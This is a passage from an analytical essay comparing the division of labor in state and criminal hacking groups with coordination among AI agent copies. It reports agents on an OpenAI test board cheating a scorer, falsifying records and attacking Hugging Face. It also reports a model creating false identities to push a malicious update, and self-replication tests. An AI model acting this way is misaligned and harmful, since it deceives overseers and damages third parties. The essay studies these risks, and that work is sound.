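
One officer could still do several jobs within the hierarchy, as Ivan Yermakov allegedly did. In the model, giving connected tasks to one officer reduces the coordination needed, because he doesn't have to pass his findings to a colleague.

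Orders work less well between agencies. *Turf Wars vs. Supply Chains*, by the security company Trellix, describes how hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been inside the Democratic National Committee's network for months when the GRU broke in to steal the same data. Trellix thinks the GRU's hackers didn't know the SVR's were there and attributes the overlap to rivalry. Secrecy could also have caused it, since an agency can't warn others away from victims it keeps secret.

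Public charges have also made the GRU's officers less useful for secret work. According to SWP, analysts now follow the accused units so closely that the units risk early discovery and may have to redesign operations at considerable expense. Hiring outsiders is one way to avoid this. Some criminal developers already make tools for espionage. The Russia-based makers of DanaBot offered one version of their malware to criminals and another for espionage, which sent stolen data only to servers in Russia. SWP thinks the users of the espionage version may have been working for a state.

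### China's contractors and the quartermaster

China's government employs some of its hackers and buys the services of others. It has placed military hackers in a Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. This force plans attacks on other countries' critical infrastructure, which could lead to a serious conflict. SWP reports that the Ministry of State Security leaves much of the less dangerous spying to more than 100 companies. This division fits Coase's reasoning, because attacks that might start a war are better left to hackers the government can closely supervise.

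Files leaked from I-Soon, one of the companies, and a competitor, Knownsec, show ordinary offices with human resources departments and sales quotas, according to Trellix. Salespeople with quotas have to look for customers instead of waiting for orders as an officer can, so contractors have a reason to collect access and tools before the state asks for them.

Contractors may also take risks the ministry would not. In April 2020, a researcher at the contractor Sichuan Silence used a previously unknown flaw to attack 81,000 firewalls. When defenders began repairing them, he deployed ransomware to cover his tracks. The US Treasury later said the ransomware could have made a victim's oil rigs malfunction, endangering the workers.

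Different Chinese hacking groups often use the same tools and relays. Trellix credits Mandiant with the "quartermaster" hypothesis, which holds that a central supplier provides them. SWP uses the same term for the officials who assign work to contractors. Evidence that one role exists doesn't establish the other.

Trellix's best evidence for shared supply is Raptor Train, a network of more than 200,000 hijacked cameras, routers and other devices. Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, built it to disguise the traffic of state hackers. This shows that one supplier can serve several groups, but not that a government office decides what each group gets. The company could have sold its service to each group separately, as booter providers do with their customers.

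Trellix goes further and describes a complete assembly line, in which one group breaks into networks, records them in a shared database and hands them to another group for long-term spying. Trellix presents this as settled, but the handover theory came from another security company, Trend Micro, and Trellix's article includes no order forms or records from the database. Two groups found in the same network could also have broken in separately. The theory is still plausible, because breaking in quickly and staying unnoticed for years require different habits.

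A shared supply of hacked machines can make losses easier to replace. American authorities announced in January 2024 that the FBI had removed malware from hundreds of routers in another Chinese network, the KV-botnet. Trellix reports that automated scanners rebuilt the network's supply of machines within weeks, because the outdated routers had no security fixes. The spies who used the network didn't have to rebuild it themselves.

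### North Korea's transfers

North Korea seems to rely less on fixed teams. *Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023* (Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) describes task forces whose tools, and probably people, came from several hacking groups. One task force targeted research on COVID-19 treatments and later turned to defectors, defense and cryptocurrency. Pandemic border closures had cut off some hackers abroad from government support, and Andariel used ransomware to pay for its spying.

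North Korean hackers also move between intrusion groups, remote IT work and management, and early members of the Lazarus Group now train and supervise new recruits, according to CyberScoop's *North Korea’s ‘state-run syndicate’ looks at cyber operations as a survival mechanism*. These transfers help preserve knowledge when the government closes a unit. People who have worked in several roles also need less explanation from colleagues, which makes coordination easier, but they have less time to master any one role.

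The evidence for transfers is weaker than the number of reports suggests. Michael Barnhart led both the 2023 study and the later DTEX report that CyberScoop's article relies on. Investigators mostly see shared tools and servers and infer that people moved. Barnhart and colleagues suggest that hackers from different groups may instead share an office or even a computer.

Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya (2026) provide some independent support in *Beyond Lazarus*. They found that North Korea's remote IT workers often use the same internet relays as its intrusion teams. They also cite analysts who believe that hackers from the United Front Department, which the government dismantled in 2024, moved to the country's intelligence agencies.

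Clifford and colleagues think Kim Jong-un reorganizes the agencies deliberately, so that they compete for his favor and none becomes powerful enough to threaten him. If so, he protects himself in a way that makes the agencies harder to coordinate. Outsiders can observe new names and transfers but not his reasons, and some changes may have been responses to the pandemic or to shifts in policy.

State units also rent from criminals when that is easier. The North Korean group Andariel worked with the Play ransomware group in 2024. Another North Korean group, Moonstone Sleet, deployed its own ransomware in 2024 and used Qilin's in 2025.

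### Pay, secrecy, control and losses

| | Pay | Secrecy | Control | Replacing losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Military salary | Separate units and departments | Orders and rank | New officers can fill the posts |
| Chinese contractors | Sales to the state | A company stands between the state and the attack | Contracts and future orders | Other companies can take over |
| North Korea | Privileges for families; earnings go to the state | False identities and relays abroad | Political vetting, rivalry and family ties | Transfers and a school system that trains recruits |
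| Conti | Wages, fines and commissions | Aliases; some staff don't know the purpose | Managers and the threat of dismissal | Constant recruiting |
| LockBit | About 80 per cent of each ransom | Aliases and separate affiliates | Access to the panel and unlocking tools | Invitations and affiliates from rival groups |

LockBit offers the largest rewards for success. An affiliate who collects one $400,000 ransom keeps $320,000. A Conti coder on $2,000 a month would need more than 13 years to earn that much. But the affiliate gets nothing if the attack fails. Wages suit jobs such as testing, whose effect on any single ransom is hard to measure, and spying, which may produce nothing useful for months.

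In North Korea, the money hackers make goes to the state. Families of talented students receive extra rations and permission to live in Pyongyang, while IT workers have to pay a bribe to get a particular posting abroad. The government excludes candidates with relatives in other countries. People whose relatives all live in North Korea have more to lose if they run away, so this rule probably helps with control as well as secrecy.

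Secrecy conflicts with coordination in every form of organization. Conti's managers used a chat server to reach hundreds of people, and LockBit used a panel to track affiliates, victims and payments. These tools made the work easier to coordinate, but they also exposed much of the operation to anyone who broke into them. LockBit even stored its users' passwords unencrypted.

Markets replace workers quickly but depend more on reputation. After police in twelve countries seized LockBit's systems, its revenue fell by almost 80 per cent, according to Chainalysis figures in *Inside LockBit*. The group kept operating, and similar usernames suggest that at least seven affiliates stayed or came back. Most users of its new panel were beginners, which suggests that experienced people were harder to recruit. A military unit can order an experienced officer to stay, but it can't hire outsiders as quickly.

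### What managers do

The five people with the most contacts in Conti's chats were all managers. *Money Over Morals* concludes that the managers who oversaw the work, paid salaries and approved expenses appear to have been the group's most important members. But the number of contacts is an imperfect measure of importance. Employees used this chat server to ask for their pay, so whoever controlled the money would have had many contacts even if the coders mattered more.

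Part of a manager's job is to reduce how many people have to talk to one another. The 81 people in Mango's budget could form 3,240 pairs. If five of them led teams and reported to Mango, and the rest reported to those five, there would be only 81 reporting lines. Specialists would spend less time on coordination, but a mistake or absence at the top would affect everyone.

Managers also decide between competing needs that no specialist can compare. Conti sometimes borrowed from one department's budget to pay another's urgent bills. An administrator knows that the servers need money and a coder knows that wages are late, but someone has to choose which to pay first. Managers make similar decisions about ransoms, which Conti's leaders debated at length, and about which victim to assign the best hackers to.

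Operations can also fail in the handoff between specialists, even if each has done good work. Mango complained to Stern that victims sometimes waited half a day for an answer, which made affiliates nervous. In 2024, people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from the cryptocurrency project Munchables without making sure they could launder it, then returned it because they had trouble doing so.

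State agencies have to keep their own teams from interfering with one another, which intelligence officers call deconfliction. Guerrero-Saade (2019) explains in *King of the hill* that allied agencies do this through a bureaucratic process, while hackers from rival countries can't coordinate and sometimes build checks for other intruders into their malware. Software can detect another intruder on a machine, but it can't determine which of two allied agencies should leave, because that depends on what each agency wants and how much it can safely tell the other.

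Conti's boss, Stern, stopped answering messages in mid-January 2022, and Check Point Research found repeated complaints about unpaid salaries over the following weeks. A few days before the leak, a member called Frances told colleagues to take two or three months off because the group was attracting too much attention and its bosses were missing. Yet new victims kept appearing on Conti's website. Apparently, people who already had a network to attack and a share to earn could continue for a while without Stern, but those who depended on him for wages could not.

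## How copies of one AI model have divided work among themselves

Copies of an AI model are running instances that start with the same skills, each with its own task and context. People divide intrusion campaigns partly because few of them master all the skills required. That reason doesn't apply to copies, but they may still split the work to do several things at once, or because one context can't hold all the information needed.

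A human designer can write the roles in advance. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) cites MetaGPT, which assigns its agents software engineering roles, and ChatDev, which simulates a software company. The Supervisor and Executor that CrowdStrike found had roles like these. Or a lead agent can divide the job during the work, as Vapor Panda's main agent did.

Agents can also work out for themselves who does what, without anyone assigning roles. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, describes research on these groups as the study of what structure emerges from the agents' interactions, rather than how well they perform in a given structure. These arrangements can overlap. In July 2026, lead agents emerged among more than a thousand agents that nobody had organized.

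### The message board

That month, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a software repository they all used.

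*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote the paper with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

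About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The investigators describe no division of labor between the two models.

Within hours, the agents with impossible tasks had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Their common goal was a general method of fooling this scorer, and most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to find clues about it there. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had calculated.

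### A coordinator and its recruiters

About ten hours after one agent started the board, another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. Because an agent's budget limits how long it can work, the first agent sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer decided to build a way to delegate work instead of doing everything itself, partly because it saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the board.

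This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, most of them for three projects: replacing the programs under test with easier ones, falsifying the agents' records, and tampering with the grading. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, by which time other coordinators had become more active. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

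The copies had the same training but took different jobs because their circumstances differed. For experiments that might end an agent's run, the coordinator often assigned a long-running agent to look for volunteers among agents with little budget left. An agent with days of work ahead could manage a project, while one that was about to stop would lose less if a test ended its run. Agents also had different information, depending on what they had tried and which messages they had read.

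Of the messages and files on the board that the investigators could classify, roughly half shared information or ideas, and a quarter asked for something. Only about 5 per cent were attempts to direct the work, such as assignments, plans and requests to wait.

The attack on Hugging Face began in much the same way. One agent found working logins on 10 July and posted them for everyone. After it made another discovery the next morning, hundreds of others left their projects to join in. They specialized in what they called "lanes", and several agents took on assigning others to lanes. The original coordinator sent some assignments but did not lead the attack.

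An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour labeled 97 as wanting the scorer's code or information about it, and only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labor. The investigators had little time to check the labels. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to find something useful, and took a role in the division of labor afterwards.

Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. By then, all 11 agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply. The attack may have depended on its coordinators, as Conti's salaried staff depended on Stern, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that it is impossible to tell.

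### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents shared files and machines, so one could easily ruin another's work. To prevent this, they developed signals, using HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to ask them to break off, and VETO to block a proposal. They also called the agent responsible for a particular resource its "owner".

In one case, a team had put a modified test program in a shared store that only its owner, an agent called B, was supposed to change. The program disappeared and B didn't answer. Another agent, D, had a copy, but wasn't sure whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the program missing. D looked at how a teammate had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the program when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D, and let D make any further changes.

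The signals didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its request to hold.

Although the agents were copies, they did not automatically know what the others had done. At least two apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, after the main list of messages had grown too long to read comfortably. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox, but others imitated the second design. However, agents often understood very short messages without the context a reader would normally need. The investigators suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, copies may need to explain less to each other than human specialists do.

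The agents also needed a way to trust one another, a problem criminal forums handle with reputations and guarantors. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted to having impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, so that readers could check whether messages came from the same agent. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

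### The agents that gave up their runs

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task for the others. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working, so no agent could observe its own grading. Several agents left behind programs that would report to the board when the scorer started. If a program malfunctioned, the agent that left it could fail its task, and that agent would never see the result of the experiment. On 11 July, about half a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare such a test, which revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

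Other tests could leave an agent unable to finish its task. One volunteer went ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". On 9 July, a volunteer announced a test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

Recruiters pressured agents that hesitated. After one agent tried to postpone a test it had promised, another argued that the first agent could no longer get a valid score anyway and that the result could help hundreds. The first agent appears to have agreed, although the investigators aren't sure it carried out the test. An agent with a very large budget left also gave in after others urged it to sacrifice its run.

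Many of the volunteers sacrificed little, because they thought they had already failed. The agent that had first suggested reporting on the scorer had more to lose. It prepared its own test but deleted it minutes before submitting, because it decided the test put its score at too much risk.

Even so, the investigators noticed no agents that used the others' work while contributing nothing, and they saw only a few explicit trades. A LockBit affiliate works for 80 per cent of a ransom, but these agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return. Nobody gave them roles on the board, but OpenAI's training may partly explain their willingness to cooperate. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain situations.

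### The one that declined

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few limited what they did. One decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the company's stolen logins.

The investigators describe only one agent that refused to take part at all. That agent concluded that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets and that it should avoid the activity itself. The other agents that didn't join may have had different reasons, such as being busy with their own projects.

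A search of all the transcripts found that three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. A worker who quietly refuses is a much smaller problem for a criminal group than one who goes to the police.

The agents sometimes heeded each other's ethical objections. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The first agent dropped the idea, although the group was already using a hacked machine.

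### What OpenAI supplied

OpenAI paid for the computing and gave some agents budgets large enough to work for days. The agents never had to earn money, rent a server or replace an account that an AI company had closed. They did take over a test machine that someone else had rented, mainly because it gave them easier access to the internet. For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks.

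The agents didn't need lasting identities either, because a name had to be trustworthy for only a few days and losing a reputation had no long-term consequences. They had no ransom to divide or launder. OpenAI had also unintentionally given them a reason to cooperate by assigning many of them impossible tasks at the same time.

Some of the agents' knowledge outlasted them. The founder passed on its notes before its budget ran out, and a later group of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted the signatures. But both depended on OpenAI's repository continuing to store the messages.

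### How much the investigation can show

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were, and they can't rule out that it lied.

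At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained actions that the agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but skillful falsification would have been harder to find. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI could remove confidential material, and it limited the investigators to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

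A test of the data's completeness, using 100 randomly chosen messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motives. The coordinator's 10 per cent share of assignments is less certain because it compares totals from two different ways of identifying an assignment.

It is also unclear how much the coordination achieved. The investigators think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even given a long time. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and its plan to replace the test programs may have rested on a misunderstanding of how they were loaded. Nobody ran a comparable set of agents that couldn't communicate, so there is no baseline for judging how much the message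 board helped or distracted the group.

### One agent against a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons in controlled experiments. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team. In the first, the agents never communicated and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent divided the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a lead agent with some direct discussion between the other agents.

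All the designs had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so a team couldn't win just by using more computing. These are the average success rates for three of the five designs:

| Task | One agent | Team with a lead agent | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
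| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |

Across all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but the differences between tasks were much larger. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while others looked at regulation and operations, and the lead agent could then combine their findings.

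Crafting an object in Minecraft requires steps that depend on one another. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking the materials and a third to crafting. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because looking up the recipe took almost no time and every agent could already see the materials. Messages between the agents used computing power that the team needed for the task.

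Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams tend to do worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less left to improve. This threshold correctly predicted the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two kinds of task they added later. But the threshold is uncertain because it comes from dividing one estimated effect by another. The first was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the second was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for having only six kinds of task. Office work is also an exception, since agents that debated as equals raised the success rate from 63 to 66 per cent.

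The one clear advantage of a lead agent was that it checked the others' work. Errors in which an agent overlooked something already established fell from 16–25 per cent with a single agent to about 8 per cent in teams with a lead. But those teams needed more discussion, with nearly four times as many rounds of reasoning as a single agent. Teams that combined a lead with direct discussion needed more than six times as many.

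### What the experiments mean for hacking

The command-line tasks included system administration and security, so they come closest to an operator's work. But the researchers tested each combination of model and design on only 20 of them, so the margin of error was about 20 percentage points. The differences in that row of the table are too small to support any conclusion about intrusions.

The token budgets were also tiny. The average trial used 4,800 tokens, while Vapor Panda's planners processed about 1.4 billion in a single intrusion. With so few tokens, every message to another agent leaves fewer for reasoning. On the OpenAI message board, each new agent brought its own budget, so a larger group had more computing power as well as more agents to coordinate. An attacker who can afford more agents may therefore benefit from a team that would have underperformed in the experiment.

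The poor results of teams without communication are also weak evidence about agents that attack separate victims. In the experiments, a program had to combine several answers to the same question into one without comparing them. When the Cairn hacker's agents attacked websites, a failure at one didn't spoil a success at another. When each step inside a company's network depends on what the last one revealed, the work is more like the Minecraft task.

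Larger teams eventually become inefficient. In a smaller test by Kim and colleagues, an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best in a team of seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five agents under a lead. The researchers estimate that going from three agents to six would nearly triple the rounds of reasoning, an increase similar to the rising coordination costs in the earlier model of specialists. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, though this doesn't show which team built the best application.

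None of these teams had close to 1,200 agents. But the agents on the message board didn't all have to talk to each other, and many worked in smaller groups on separate projects.

### Why teams fail

Cemri and colleagues studied more than 200 tasks in seven systems that coordinate AI agents and found that teams often did little better than a single agent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes the causes of failure they identified. About 42 per cent of failures came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37 per cent came from problems between agents, which lost information or worked from conflicting assumptions. Most of the rest came from poor checking.

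Better models may not remove these problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that even capable team members can fail if the team's organization is flawed. Kim and colleagues cite other research that found teams' advantage shrinks as models improve, because a single agent can do more. Both could be true, since better models might make teams less necessary without making them much better organized.

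A team can also look better than it is if it has more tools or information than the single agent it is compared with. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that a single agent with the same tools and information as a team often does as well or better, at much lower cost.

### Do role names matter?

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) offers a proof that a team of copies is sometimes equivalent to one agent. Suppose every member runs on the same model with the same settings and can see everything that has happened so far. At each step, one member receives its role instructions and the shared history, then writes the next message. A single agent could switch to the same instructions and read the same history, so it would have the same chance of writing any given message. The two histories would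 therefore remain equally likely after that step. Repeating the argument for every step gives

P(whole record | team) = P(whole record | one agent that switches roles).

The proof shows that separate agents add nothing under these conditions. Role instructions may still help, because the single agent receives them too. The proof doesn't apply when copies see different text, and it doesn't account for the time saved when they work simultaneously. The Supervisor and Executor, for example, probably benefited from separate contexts, but they might have worked just as well under other names.

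To test whether role names themselves make a difference, researchers would have to compare two teams with the same number of copies, the same contexts and the same budget, and name the roles in only one. Kim and colleagues varied which agents communicated and whether one led the others, so their results don't show whether the names matter.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of how copies of one model divide work. Its agents chose their own roles for each task, and a group of eight used 5,006 different role names. In a group of 64, more than half of the names appeared only once, and the agents formed no more than two levels of management. No agent settled into a permanent job, and since they could change jobs so easily, a role name probably describes the task at hand more than any special skill.

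Training can produce more lasting specialists. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven agents played a game in which some had to clean so that others could collect apples. Nobody assigned them roles, but three collected 57 to 60 apples each, three collected none and cleaned, and one hardly moved. But each agent had its own trained addition to the model, so they were no longer exact copies.

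The same study shows that a successful team may not have divided its work. Two agents scored well together in a cooking game, but each could still prepare and deliver food when the researchers put it in the kitchen alone. In another kitchen, where the layout forced the agents to cooperate, neither could deliver anything alone.

Calling B the "owner" on OpenAI's message board also meant that D should not interfere while B was there. Both had a copy of the missing program, and either could have restored it. Once B stopped answering, D needed a way to decide when it could take over.

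## Could one agent or many copies fill every role?

The attack on the pump maker took at least six people. On OpenAI's message board, copies of the same model took on several different jobs. The argument that agents could do every job in a campaign has five premises:

1. Each role is a bundle of tasks.
2. Agents can do those tasks reliably enough and for long enough.
3. Copies can coordinate at a tolerable cost.
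4. The organization can buy or avoid whatever needs a legal person, a body or a stranger's trust.
5. The organization can pay for its computing.

If all five are true, a population of copies could fill every role. A single agent doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, but it has to do all the work and keep track of everything itself.

### What a list of tasks leaves out

Breaking a role into tasks can hide what makes a worker valuable. Stern's tasks at Conti, such as paying salaries and approving expenses, look easy to automate, but people followed his orders because he controlled the money and could dismiss them. Vapor Panda's operator knew about files stolen years earlier and saw that they would help against the Greek victim, which few people would think to list among an operator's tasks.

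A defender of the argument can answer that a campaign needs only the results of each job, which agents might get in another way. Agents draw no salary, so they don't need someone like Stern to pay them. An archive that every copy can search would replace some of the operator's memory. This answer works better for jobs inside the group than for dealings with outsiders. The pump maker wants to negotiate with someone who can agree on a price and make the gang stick to it. An agent can promise that only if whoever controls it will keep the promise.

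### Strong at programming, weak at stealth

METR's tests give the best reason to doubt that agents are reliable enough. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) draws on six benchmarks, information from AI companies and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Agents could rebuild some complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks, but they did significantly worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

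A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years needs those weaker skills, which may also be harder to improve. An agent can test a program it has rebuilt by running it, but an agent inside a network can't easily tell whether defenders have noticed it, because they may watch it without reacting.

However, agents don't have to be very reliable if the attacker can afford to fail. Suppose each attempt on a network has a 10 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the agent out for good. Otherwise it can try again. If *p* is the chance of success and *a* the chance of an alert, the agent eventually gets in with probability

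*p* / (*p* + *a*),

which is 25 per cent here. A criminal with 1,200 possible victims can expect 300 break-ins and needn't worry much about the alerts. An intelligence officer with one target will probably lose it. If the agent alerted defenders only 2 per cent of the time, its chance would rise to 83 per cent without its getting any better at breaking in. Agents may therefore be reliable enough for mass theft long before they are reliable enough for patient spying.

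### How much one agent can keep in mind

A single agent never has to explain its work to a colleague, but its context can fill up. Vapor Panda's planners processed 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, though most of a total like that can come from rereading the same text.

An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record at every step and rereads the whole record each time would read about 1,000 × *n*² / 2 tokens in *n* steps. The total would reach 1.4 billion after about 1,670 steps, though the record itself would be only 1.67 million tokens long. A context window of a million tokens would fill up after 1,000 steps, and the agent would have to summarize or discard some of the record to continue.

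If ten copies divide the steps equally and each rereads only its own record, together they read about 140 million tokens, a tenth of what a single agent would read, and no record exceeds 170,000 tokens. This is a reason to divide work even among identical workers. But the saving shrinks whenever one copy needs to know what another has done.

The AI safety group Palisade Research split a task between agents for this reason. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could break into a server and install a working AI model on it. They mostly used Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One agent broke in and then started a second agent, which began with a fresh context and copied the model.

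The handoff often failed. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the server in 30 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, but a second agent started in only 15 of those 30. Nine runs produced a working copy. A smaller but newer Qwen model started the second agent in 27 of 28 cases, though it often failed later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had enough context to do both jobs alone and succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. Opus was also a stronger model, so its result doesn't show that one agent is better than two.

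A single agent also takes longer. Working nonstop, it would have needed 96 days for the hundred break-ins that the Cairn hacker's agents completed in about three weeks. A single agent could perhaps run a slow campaign against one victim, but a broad campaign needs several agents working at once.

The difference between one agent and many copies is smaller than it sounds. An agent that summarizes its work and continues with an empty context depends on its notes, just as a new copy would.

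### Coordination when everyone has the same skills

The main objection to teams of copies is that in Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams did worse than a single agent when each step depended on the last. Hacking steps inside a network often depend on each other in this way.

However, copies could coordinate more easily than people, since they seem to understand one another's short messages. In the earlier model of a team of specialists, cutting the coordination cost, λ, to a tenth would raise the best team size from 25 to 2,500.

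But copies also gain less from specializing because they start with the same skills. The exponent θ, which measures that gain, was ½ in the example. If it is 0.1, the best team size is one at the original coordination cost and about 13 at a tenth of that cost. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the time that copies save by working simultaneously. Still, the example suggests that low coordination costs alone won't make enormous teams worthwhile.

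Coordination is easiest when each copy attacks a different website, because the copies then have little need for it. The assumption that copies can coordinate is therefore fairly safe for broad campaigns, but much less certain for a large team inside one network.

### Persuading strangers

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded an agent trying to win a stranger's trust. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews, reports that although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created several false identities on GitHub and tried to persuade an open-source programmer to add a malicious update to a popular program.

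After the attempt failed, the model altered its activity history to look innocent and considered creating another identity. AISI found that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 tests, most of them by Mythos 5. In some cases, agents discussed with one another how to win engineers' trust.

This failure shows that a new identity is easier to create than a trusted one, though a single case doesn't show how often such attempts would work. Attackers can try to automate the waiting period before a new account is trusted. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes a contractor that was building a system to run more than 100,000 social media accounts for political influence. Language models would imitate ordinary browsing for a while before the accounts began posting. Such accounts would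 look established, but they would lack the history of honest deals that a buyer on a criminal forum looks for.

The organization can also hire people, as Conti did through ordinary job sites, or pay money mules and brokers. Some campaigns can avoid these jobs, since spies who only read email have no stolen money to launder.

This reply supports a different conclusion, that a campaign could be run mostly by agents, with people hired where needed. An organization that buys a name from a mule doesn't have to automate the mule's job, but a person still fills that role, so the reply doesn't show that agents could fill every role.

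### Paying for computing, or stealing it

Computing is cheap compared with a ransom. Air and colleagues put the rental cost of the processor that ran their smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, renting one for a year costs $17,520, so the $320,000 that an affiliate keeps from the pump maker's ransom would pay for 18 processors for a year.

Interruptions to computing are a bigger problem than its price. Help Net Security describes a botnet that used stolen credentials to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. A human gang that loses its accounts still has people who can open new ones, but an organization made only of agents may have nobody left to restart it if all its computing stops at once.

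Agents could reduce this danger by installing copies on machines they break into. In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. AISI later tested some of the necessary skills separately, including buying computing from a cloud company and passing financial services' identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

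Those tasks were simplified. The models did best at obtaining money and computing, and worse at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought the models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. It had also not seen any model try to replicate unprompted.

Air and colleagues joined breaking in and copying into one test. These are the results for the first server, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

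| Model | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models installed the largest Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because their makers keep the weights (the numbers that define a model) on company computers. A criminal organization that ran on Claude and moved to stolen machines in this way would continue with less capable agents.

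Copies could also make further copies. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. A person gave only the first instruction. If each step had the 33 per cent success rate of the first server, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that such a chain is possible than that it is likely.

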